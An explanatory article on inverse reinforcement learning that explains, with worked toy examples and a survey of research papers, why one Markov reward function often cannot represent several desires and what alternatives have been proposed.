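# Why one reward function cannot always represent several desires in inverse reinforcement learning, and the proposed alternatives

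## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world or to each action in a state, and trains a machine to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning begins with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The person, animal or machine that produced the behaviour is the demonstrator, and each recorded sequence of states and actions is a demonstration.

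Biologists have used these methods to study animals, and engineers have used them to train machines for tasks that are easier to show than to describe. According to the retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, people in the early to mid 2010s also expected to use them for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans actually want. Economists independently developed almost the same mathematics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields share their central equations.

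### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the demonstrator takes an action in the current one. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ². *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) uses driving as an example. The state might include the car's speed, fuel and lane, and the positions of nearby cars. On a slippery road the transitions are uncertain, because a driver who steers left may still go straight.

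A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a demonstration is the sum of its rewards after discounting. The action value Q(s, a) is the return a demonstrator can expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there.

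Suppose a hungry walker at a crossroads can either buy a sandwich on the spot, worth 5 to her, and stop, or walk on to the square, which is worth nothing in itself, and eat a hot meal there worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking on has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, more than the sandwich. With a discount factor of 0.8, its value is only 4.8, so she should buy the sandwich.

### The inverse problem has too many answers

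Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem in its standard form. Given a Markov decision process without its reward function, and either the demonstrator's policy or a set of demonstrations, the task is to find a reward function for which that behaviour is optimal. They characterised the full set of solutions for a known policy. The set is large and always includes the constant reward function, which gives every state the same reward, so every policy has the same return and is therefore optimal.

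As Vroman summarises their method, they chose, from all the reward functions that fit, one that makes the loss from a single step away from the observed policy as large as possible, with a preference for small reward values. This gives a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, and the solution has non-zero rewards in only a few states. These criteria are sensible, but they come from the analyst, and nothing in the observed behaviour supports them.

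Excluding the constant function still leaves different reward functions that explain the same behaviour. If the walker instead gets a reward of 9 for setting off towards the square and −4 for eating there, setting off still has the value 9 + 0.9 × (−4) = 5.4, and the sandwich is still worth 5. Someone who watches her at the crossroads can't tell whether she likes hot meals or likes setting off for the square and puts up with the meal.

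The general trick is potential shaping. Choose any number h(s) for each state, and replace the reward by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

Each state's bonus, h, is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so the comparison between actions never changes. In the walker's case, h is 10 for the square and 0 everywhere else. Because h can be chosen in infinitely many ways, infinitely many reward functions produce the same behaviour.

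### The standard recipe

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so a method that assumes perfect behaviour will find no useful explanation for most of what people do. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) presents a simple method that allows for mistakes, called maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

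The analyst first chooses features, which are measurable properties φ of a state and action, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

For highway driving, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists features such as a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Because the features are known, only their weights θ have to be inferred, which leaves one unknown number per feature instead of one per state.

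The computer then starts from random weights and calculates the action values they imply. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues replace the maximum in the equation for Q with an average in which better actions count more, because the later steps need a smooth function and a maximum has kinks where two actions tie.

Action values turn into predicted behaviour through a Boltzmann policy, a model of a chooser who takes better actions more often but not always:

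π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

β sets how reliably the chooser picks the higher-valued option. The walker's two options differ in value by 0.4, so she walks on 55% of the time when β is 0.5 and 88% of the time when β is 5. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the values, so a careless demonstrator with strong desires can behave exactly like a careful one with weak desires. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fix β at 0.5.

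The policy gives a probability to every action on record, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-likelihood of the whole data set:

log L(θ) = Σ (over demonstrations) Σ (over steps) log π(a | s)

The computer then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, calculating how log L would change with each weight and moving all of them a small step in the direction that increases it. The slope for each feature's weight is roughly the difference between how much of that feature follows the demonstrator's action and how much follows an average action under the current policy. If her actions consistently lead to more of the feature than average, its weight goes up. The computer then recalculates the values and the policy with the new weights, and repeats.

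The worked example in the 2011 paper is a five-by-five grid with a start, a goal and some puddles. The single demonstration is a shortest path from start to goal that touches no puddle. The three features are ground, puddle and goal. Inverse reinforcement learning gives the goal the highest weight, since otherwise the demonstrator would have gone somewhere else, and gives puddles a lower weight than ground. Under these weights, the path has a probability of 0.1662. For comparison, someone who picked among four directions at random would follow a given path of just four steps about once in 256 tries.

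The demonstrator might not care about puddles at all. Many shortest paths lead to the goal, and she may have taken a dry one by luck. The method still gives puddles a low weight because this makes her path more probable. Suppose there are ten shortest paths and six cross a puddle. If puddles don't matter, each path has a probability of one in ten. If puddles are bad, the four dry paths share nearly all the probability, so hers has a probability of nearly one in four. A single demonstration is weak evidence, though, and I expect most people would want several more before believing that she was avoiding puddles.

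In a harder test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used a 16 by 16 grid with randomly chosen rewards, where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. They compared seven methods by the average reward that the learned policies earned. With 30 or more demonstrations, maximum likelihood did best. However, the true rewards in that test were a weighted sum of the features, and there was only one demonstrator, with one set of weights.

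The Boltzmann model rules out the constant reward function, which would predict random behaviour. It can't distinguish a reward function from its potential-shaped versions, because shaping doesn't change the differences between action values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions on states and actions produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves more reward functions possible, because it shows only which action is best in each state, not how bad the others are. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features narrows the possibilities, since most shaped versions of a reward can't be written as a weighted sum of the same features, but the result then depends on choosing the right features.

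Two other versions are widely used. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, models randomness in whole demonstrations instead of single actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its return, so paths with equal returns are equally likely. A later form of the model describes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Her policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with slightly different action values, and Skalse and Abate found the same ambiguity in it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced a version that combines the demonstrations with prior beliefs about which rewards are plausible. It returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead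 of one best guess, which shows how uncertain the inference is. It is slower to compute, and when reward functions predict identical behaviour, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior.

### Why not simply copy the actions?

A machine can imitate a demonstrator without a reward function by learning directly which action goes with which state. Early researchers took this approach. Vroman describes an autopilot whose rules came from recordings of people in a flight simulator. She objects that such methods give no guidance in states that no demonstration has covered. Abbeel and Ng make the same point about driving, where the traffic is different every time and repeating yesterday's steering would be dangerous.

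Abbeel and Ng cite the field's founding presupposition that a reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, three weights describe the puddle grid, and the same weights can be used to choose actions on a grid with puddles in different places. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps engineers applied the idea at scale, fitting a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%.

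The advantage depends on the reward function being simpler than the behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that under the maximum-entropy model, one can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates the policy.

Even a simple reward function that fits behaviour in one environment can lead to the wrong choice in another. Suppose the road to the square becomes a dead end. The walker's original rewards now give 0 for setting off, so she would buy the sandwich. The rewards that gave 9 for setting off fitted her old behaviour just as well, but under them she would walk into the dead end. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that even complete knowledge of a policy in one environment doesn't guarantee a reward function that leads to the best actions once the transitions change. Rawat and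 Rust note that behaviour from a second, sufficiently different environment can remove much of this ambiguity.

Whether one needs the demonstrator's true reward function depends on what it will be used for. Abbeel and Ng did not need it. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's return depends only on the discounted total of each feature it collects, so a machine that nearly matches the demonstrator's totals earns nearly the same return, whatever her weights are. But a reward function that only produces good driving isn't enough for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator desires.

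### Four assumptions in "one reward function"

Some of the method's assumptions have little to do with the number of desires. The analyst has to pick the right features, know the transitions and have a reasonably accurate model of the demonstrator's errors, since a bias or a false belief can be mistaken for a desire. Four further assumptions are inherent in the idea of one reward function, and all of them appear in the formulas above.

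The weighted sum combines several desires into a single number. The driver in Abbeel and Ng's example has half a dozen desires, which trade off against one another at fixed rates, so a large enough gain in speed makes up for any given loss of following distance.

That number also does not depend on the past, because the features φ(s, a) describe only the present state and action. For someone who wants one coffee in the morning, the third cup gets the same reward as the first, unless the state includes the number of cups already drunk.

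The same weights θ apply at every step of a demonstration. A mouse might look for water, drink, and then go exploring. One fixed reward function can cover the whole outing if the state includes thirst, but the reward appears to change partway through if the observer records only the mouse's position.

Finally, the weights are the same in every demonstration, even though the goals behind them may differ. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who heads for the shop at a safe speed one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Similarly, some people in a railway station are there to catch a train and others to meet someone. Much of the earlier work on learning from several demonstrators assumed that they all wanted the same thing and differed only in how reliably they pursued it. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues dropped that assumption and sorted the demonstrations into groups, each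 with its own weights.

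## Which combinations of desires one reward function can express

A weighted sum of several desires, like the driver's, is itself one reward function. Someone who cares twice as much about food as about water has the reward function

r(s, a) = 2 × r_food(s, a) + r_water(s, a)

where r_food and r_water count the food and water that each action brings. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, meaning its average return over everything that chance might do. Returns are sums, so the expected return under the combined reward is 2 × J_food(π) + J_water(π), as long as both desires have the same discount factor. The same holds for a hundred desires with fixed rates of exchange between them. The rates can even differ from state to state.

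One reward function can also represent any deterministic policy that ignores the past, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) construct such a function by assigning +1 to the action the policy takes in each state and −1 to every other action. So even if a demonstrator has many conflicting desires, some reward function makes her behaviour optimal as long as she resolves the conflict the same way each time she is in the same state.

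One reward function can therefore represent several desires in some cases but not in others, depending on how the desires combine and on how much of the demonstrator's preferences the function has to reproduce.

### Only a weighted sum keeps the whole ranking

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a scalar Markov reward, a single number that depends only on the current state and action, can replace several rewards. They start with k reward functions and a rule that ranks all policies using only their k expected returns. A scalar reward can replace this rule if it ranks every pair of policies the same way when the states, actions, transitions, starting point and discount factor are unchanged.

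They prove (Theorem 1) that if any scalar Markov reward can replace the rule, then a weighted sum of the original k rewards can. So if no choice of weights reproduces the ranking, no other scalar Markov reward will.

The proof represents each policy as a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. Each number is the average discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. All k expected returns are therefore linear functions of the list, and so is the expected return of any scalar reward that might replace the k rewards.

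If two policies have the same expected return on each of the k desires, the rule must rank them equally, so the scalar reward must also give them equal returns. A linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those functions, plus a constant. The rest of the proof shows that there are enough policies for this result to apply.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Suppose each member ranks gambles by expected utility, the group does so too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Replacing members with desires gives nearly the same statement as Theorem 1. Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and allowed every possible gamble over them, whereas a decision process can have infinitely many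 trajectories, and its policies produce only some of the possible gambles. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's theorem can fail under these looser conditions, so they needed a new proof.

They then applied the theorem to four natural ways of combining desires. A scalar Markov reward cannot express any of them, except in cases where the combining rule is nearly trivial.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough anyway |
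|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By expected return on the first desire, with later desires only breaking ties | No two of the rewards differ in a way that matters: each is constant, or ranks policies exactly like another or exactly opposite to it |
| Best worst case | By the smallest of the expected returns | The same desire does worst under every policy |
| Counting thresholds | By how many desires reach a set level | No change of policy moves any desire across its threshold |
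| One threshold first | By the first desire until it reaches a set level, then by the second | Both rewards rank policies identically, no policy gets above the threshold, or every policy reaches it |

### Food and water in a single state

A small example shows why. It has one state and two actions. Action f yields one unit of food, action w yields one unit of water, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always choosing f gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units of food and no water, written (10, 0). Always choosing w gives (0, 10). Choosing the action by a fair coin toss at every step gives expected returns of (5, 5).

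A person who judges a policy by the smaller of its two returns prefers the coin, which scores 5, to the other two policies, which each score 0.

No single reward function agrees with her. Since there is only one state, a reward function is two numbers, x for f and y for w. Always f has a return of 10x, always w has a return of 10y, and the coin has an expected return of 5x + 5y. That is the average of the other two returns, so it can't be higher than both, whatever x and y are. The best one can do is to set x equal to y, which makes all three policies tie.

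A single reward function can't express thresholds either, for the same reason. Suppose she wants an expected return of at least 4 units of each. A policy that chooses f with probability p has returns of 10p and 10(1 − p), so she is satisfied only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Under a single reward function, the return is 10y + 10p(x − y). This is linear in p, so it can't be higher between 0.4 and 0.6 than at both p = 0 and p = 1.

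If f and w are the only actions, one reward function can express a strict priority for food, because more food always means less water and the reward for water never affects a comparison. This no longer works once there is a third action, rest, that yields nothing. Suppose food has a weight of 1,000 and water a weight of 1. A policy that chooses f with probability 0.0005 and otherwise rests has an expected food return of 0.005, so it scores 5. Always choosing w scores 10, although the person would take any gain in food over any amount of water. A larger weight doesn't help, because the same problem occurs when the probability of choosing f is small enough.

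One reward function can express a hundred desires if the trade-offs between them are fixed, but it can fail to express even one desire. Skalse and Abate also looked at people who have one desire but care less about each additional unit, or who would rather have a certain 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually describe such people with a curved function of the total, such as its logarithm. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has returns that equal such a curved function of another reward's returns over all conceivable trajectories. It can only stretch and shift those returns.

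### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started with a task rather than with several rewards. In their setup, a designer has to write a reward function that will lead a learner to carry out the task, which might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward function captures.

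One of Skalse and Abate's examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going left is acceptable, and so is always going up, but changing direction is not. They explain that if two policies are optimal under a reward function, a policy that mixes their actions must be optimal too. A reward function that makes all four steady directions optimal therefore also makes changing direction optimal.

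A smaller example has two states with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states. For instance, someone may want to eat out exactly once a day, at lunch or at dinner. If a reward function makes both ways of doing this optimal, then both choices are optimal at each meal, so eating out twice and cooking twice are optimal too. The reward for dinner can't depend on what happened at lunch, because the state at dinner doesn't include it.

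These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For any finite environment, a linear program can either find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

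They also tried a more lenient test, which requires every acceptable policy to have a higher return than every unacceptable one but lets the acceptable policies' returns differ. The desire to eat out *at most* once a day passes this test. No reward function makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal, but a small penalty for each restaurant meal ranks all three above eating out twice. The desire to eat out *exactly* once a day fails even this test if lunch and dinner alternate. The returns of the two acceptable policies then have the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones.

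Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that several rewards can express more than one can. He counts a policy as acceptable if its expected return on each reward reaches a lower bound. For the two-state example, he used a discount factor of 0.9 and two rewards, with lower bounds of 2 and −8. One action earns (0, 0) and the other earns (1, −1). In terms of meals, the discounted number of restaurant visits must be between 2 and 8. Never eating out gives 0, which is too low, and always eating out gives 10, which is too high. If lunch and dinner alternate, eating out at only one of them gives 5.26 when that meal comes first and 4.74 when it comes second, and both are acceptable.

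Miura states the general conditions geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted action counts used in the proof of Theorem 1. One reward with one lower bound can separate good policies from bad ones exactly when no weighted average of good points is also a weighted average of bad points. Several rewards with lower bounds can separate them exactly when no bad point is a weighted average of good points.

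In the food and water example, the coin policy lies midway between always f and always w. If the coin policy is good and the other two are bad, two reward functions can express this preference but one cannot. If the coin policy is bad and the other two are good, as for someone who dislikes compromises, no number of reward functions with lower bounds can express the preference.

Miura proved a more positive result for deterministic policies. Several rewards with lower bounds can pick out any set of these policies, unless a policy in the set has the same action counts as one outside it. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of policies outside the set, which can be very large, and the rewards may not correspond to anything the demonstrator desires.

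### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what one has to assume for this to be true. They start with preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward function, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

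- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
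- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by the discount factor for that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. They are enough to guarantee a utility u for every complete history. This gives a reward function in which the reward for each step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. That reward may depend on everything that has happened, so the fifth condition is needed to make it Markov.

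The list shows what is unusual about each troublesome preference. The person who wants exactly one restaurant meal a day violates the fifth condition, because eating lunch out reverses her preference about dinner.

Judging by the smaller expected return violates independence. Always f and always w both score 0, so she is indifferent between them. Mixing each evenly with always f leaves the first unchanged, with a score of 0, but turns the second into a coin toss between food and water, which scores 5. She now strictly prefers the second mixture, but independence requires her to be indifferent between the two.

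Strict priority violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs any benefit. Suppose the possible outcomes are a good safe one, a mediocre safe one and this disaster. A gamble between the good outcome and the disaster is worse than the mediocre outcome if the disaster has any chance of happening, and better if it has none. Continuity requires some probability of disaster at which the gamble and the mediocre outcome are equally good, but no such probability exists.

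In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that meet the first three conditions, but not necessarily continuity, can be represented by a list of utilities compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this to sequences of decisions, using reward vectors instead of single rewards. It follows that someone whose preferences meet the first three conditions but fit no scalar utility must have strict priorities of some sort.

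Researchers disagree about whether these conditions are reasonable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that a scalar reward cannot represent goals that are incomparable or that can't be measured on a common scale. They would like researchers to stay open to other ways of describing goals. Bowling and colleagues mention that some philosophers consider justice and mercy incomparable, which is different from being indifferent between them.

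People violate the axioms in experiments, but Bowling and colleagues respond by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. This is a fair answer for a designer who can think carefully about what a machine should do. It helps much less in inverse reinforcement learning, where behaviour is the only evidence of the goals. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* likewise warns that a reward function may describe a demonstrator poorly unless one is sure that her preferences satisfy the axioms.

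### Is scalar reward enough?

A better-known argument about the same issue began in 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton published *Reward is enough*. They proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. They acknowledged that agents have several objectives, but wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". In their view, methods with several rewards solve special cases that a solution to the general problem would cover.

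Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that this has the relationship backwards. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so the method for vectors is the general one. They also stressed that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a person must choose once and for all between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) units of food and water. No option is better than (4, 4) in both respects, but with positive weights a and b, it scores 4a + 4b, and the larger of 10a and 10b is always more than that. No weights will ever select it. (If she may toss a coin between the extremes and cares only about averages, she can get (5, 5), and the compromise loses its appeal.)

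Vamplew and colleagues are right on this point, and Theorem 1 shows the exact extent of the limitation. Their biological argument is less convincing as a case against scalar rewards. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and sex, and how much the brain values each relative to the others changes with circumstances, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. But as with the thirsty mouse, one scalar reward can represent this if the state includes hunger.

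### Adding memory to the state

Theorem 1 keeps the states fixed. Adding a memory of whatever matters about the past to the state solves the restaurant problem. The state at dinner then includes whether the person ate out at lunch, so a reward function can reward a restaurant dinner in one case and not in the other. A common way to add this memory is a reward machine, a small automaton that moves between a few memory states as events happen and has a reward function for each move.

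Even a plain weighted sum sometimes needs a non-Markovian reward, one that depends on history as well as the current state and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing for ever is worth 1.00 in total, and working for ever is worth 3.00. Playing today and then always working is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But she faces the same choice tomorrow, and if she evaluates it afresh each day, she ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the four plans.

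Pitis proved that if desires can have different discount factors, no Markov reward can combine them in a way that respects them all and stays consistent over time.

His solution extends the state by one number for each desire. In the example, the only number needed is the weight of play relative to work. This weight starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day. Today play is worth 0.5, more than the 0.3 for work. Tomorrow it is worth only about 0.28, so she works as planned.

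Memory also helps someone who cares about the smaller of two returns. Let the state include F and W, the discounted totals of food and water so far, along with the number t of steps taken. Reward each step by the amount it adds to the smaller total, divided by 0.9^t to cancel the discounting:

reward = (min(F′, W′) − min(F, W)) / 0.9^t

F′ and W′ are the totals after the step. In the sum of discounted rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the smaller of the two final totals. If she alternates between f and w, beginning with f, the rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Their discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.729 + … = 4.74, which equals her total of water, the smaller of the two. On this extended state, an ordinary Markov reward expresses the *expected value of the smaller return*.

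It still can't express the *smaller of the two expected returns*, which the best-worst-case rule uses. Suppose she tosses a coin once, at the start, and then always chooses f if it lands heads and always chooses w if it lands tails. Her expected returns are (5, 5), so the smaller expected return is 5. But whichever way the coin lands, she gets none of one thing, so the expected value of the smaller return is 0.

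The single coin toss leads to always f half the time and always w half the time. Under any reward function, however much memory it has, the coin toss's expected return is therefore the average of the returns of those two policies. The best-worst-case rule gives the two policies 0 each and the coin toss 5, but the average of two equal values can't exceed them. Memory of the past doesn't help, because the rule also depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

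Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One can apply a function to each trajectory's returns and then average, or average first and then apply it. They found that reward machines can express some tasks that a function of a single expected return can't, and vice versa. No method they compared was both able to express nearly everything and easy to optimise.

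An extended state also has drawbacks. Exact totals can take infinitely many values, so in practice one would have to round them or limit the number of steps. An observer would also have to know what the state should record, and knowing that the demonstrator tracks food and water separately is already a large part of knowing what she wants.

### Whether the whole ranking is too much to ask

Theorem 1 requires the single reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, including bad policies that nobody would choose. Skalse and Abate argue, and Subramani and colleagues agree, that this matters in practice because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward function also has to compare the imperfect policies that the algorithm might produce. Inferior actions matter in inverse reinforcement learning too, because the demonstrator's mistakes carry information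 about how she ranks them.

If only the best policy matters, one reward function can express strict priority in any single finite environment. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap between two different food returns. A large enough weight on food makes this gap outweigh every possible difference in water, so the right policy gets the highest total reward. But the necessary weight depends on the environment, so the designer has to know something about the achievable returns in advance.

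A single reward function still cannot express the best-worst-case rule. Skalse and Abate proved that the optimal policies under a reward function are always those that choose, in each state, only from some fixed set of good actions. A policy that has to randomise, like playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, is therefore never the only optimal one. In the food and water example, if the rewards are unequal, an optimiser always chooses f or always chooses w, and the smaller return is 0. If the rewards are equal, either of these policies is as good as tossing the coin. Approximating the rule by a single reward can thus lose everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate leave open how large such losses can be in general.

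Asking only for the right optimal policy is also too easy a test. The recipe of +1 and −1 passes it for every deterministic policy that ignores the past, but only restates the policy. Finding a suitable reward function in one environment is also not enough, because Abel and colleagues found tasks that have one in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

An observer can miss this difficulty. Suppose he watches the person who tosses a coin between food and water at every step, and fits a Boltzmann policy with one reward function. If f and w have equal rewards, the policy chooses each half the time, which matches her behavior exactly. He then wrongly concludes from the equal rewards that she would be just as satisfied with food alone.

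## What goes wrong when one reward function is fitted to behaviour with several aims

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even the later neural-network methods usually assume one goal behind all the demonstrations. If that assumption is false, the fitting procedure still returns a reward function with the best-fitting weights, and nothing in its output reveals the error.

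### Opposite aims can cancel out

Suppose people enter a corridor in the middle, at position 0, and an analyst records that half of them end up at −1 and half at +1. The analyst uses only one feature, the position x, so the reward for ending at x is θx. A positive θ means people prefer the right end, and a negative θ means they prefer the left.

Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of each end point is

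P(x) = exp(θx) / (exp(−θ) + 1 + exp(θ))

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the slope of the log-likelihood for this model. The slope is zero when each feature has the same average in the demonstrations as in the model's predictions, so this fitting is often called feature matching.

In the corridor, the average position in the demonstrations is 0, and the model's average position is 0 only when θ is 0. The fitted reward is therefore the same everywhere, even though everyone in the data has a strong preference, and the model predicts that a third of the people will stay in the middle. A crowd wandering at random would produce the same result. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the average stays at 0 however many people walk through.

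If the groups are unequal, the fitted reward describes a preference that nobody has. Suppose 70% go right and 30% go left. The average position is now 0.4, which gives a θ of about 0.64. The model then predicts that 55% will end on the right, 29% in the middle and 15% on the left. This amounts to a mild preference for the right, although everyone strongly prefers one side or the other.

Adding the feature x², which is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, fixes the poor fit. The computer gives x² a very large weight, and the model correctly predicts half the people at each end. The average log-likelihood per person rises from −1.099 to almost −0.693. The new reward function describes people who want to leave the middle and don't care which way they go. That may be true, for example if there is an exit at each end, but each group may instead want something that only its own end has. With one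 choice per person, the recordings fit both explanations equally well.

People with the same aim can also take different routes to it, and a method can average those routes for a reason unrelated to rewards. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, attribute this averaging to policies with only one peak. If the analyst fits a bell curve to the end points in the corridor, maximum likelihood puts its peak at 0, where nobody stops. Adversarial methods, which train a policy against a classifier trained to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, tend to make the opposite error, in which the policy can reproduce only one end point and leave out half the people.

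Freymuth and his co-authors tested their method on a path-planning task in which a walker can go up or down at each of five steps and many routes are equally efficient. They learned one reward function with many peaks. A policy trained on it afterwards found efficient routes that the policies used during learning had missed. So a variety of routes alone is not a reason to use several reward functions.

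### Two junctions

Now suppose drivers pass two junctions and can turn left or right at each. Half always turn left and half always turn right, so the recordings contain only left-left and right-right. The state at the second junction is the same whichever way a driver turned at the first.

Under any single reward function on these states, the model gives a left turn some probability p at the first junction and some probability q at the second, whatever happened at the first. The average log-likelihood per drive is

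½ log(pq) + ½ log((1 − p)(1 − q))

This is highest when p and q are both ½. Each of the four possible routes then has a probability of ¼, and the log-likelihood is log ¼ = −1.386 per drive. With one reward function for drivers who want to go left and another for drivers who want to go right, the two real routes have a probability of ½ each, and the log-likelihood is log ½ = −0.693 per drive.

Each drive is therefore twice as probable under two reward functions as under one, and a set of a hundred drives is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. The single reward function also predicts that half of all drives will combine a left turn with a right turn, which no driver does. With ten junctions, it would predict that only one drive in 512 keeps to the same direction.

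A better feature was enough in the corridor, but no feature of the current state and action can help here, because the state and action at the second junction are the same for both groups.

Feature matching can't detect the problem either, because the drivers and the model both average one left turn per drive. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, describe a "mixed policy", which picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it until the end. Taken together, the drivers follow a mixed policy. Ruiz-Serra and Harré note that the usual formulas for average feature totals apply to mixed policies unchanged. An analyst who has only the averages therefore can't tell committed drivers from drivers who toss a coin at every junction.

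This also limits Abbeel and Ng's argument that a machine doesn't need the demonstrator's true weights if it matches her feature totals. The argument works if all the demonstrators share the same weights. Suppose a driver from the left-turning group gets a reward of 1 for each left turn. Her own drives earn her 2, but a machine that matches the average of the whole population earns her only 1.

Adding the first turn to the state repairs the fit, because one reward function can then give a large bonus for repeating that turn. The log-likelihood rises to almost −0.693. But this reward function describes a driver who likes consistency and doesn't mind which way she goes, whereas each real driver cares only about going left or going right. If roadworks forced everyone to turn right at the first junction, the reward function would predict a second right turn from all of them, but half would turn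 left as soon as they could.

The state does not include the group each driver belongs to, and recordings do not show it directly. A reward function that depended on the group would amount to two reward functions written as one formula.

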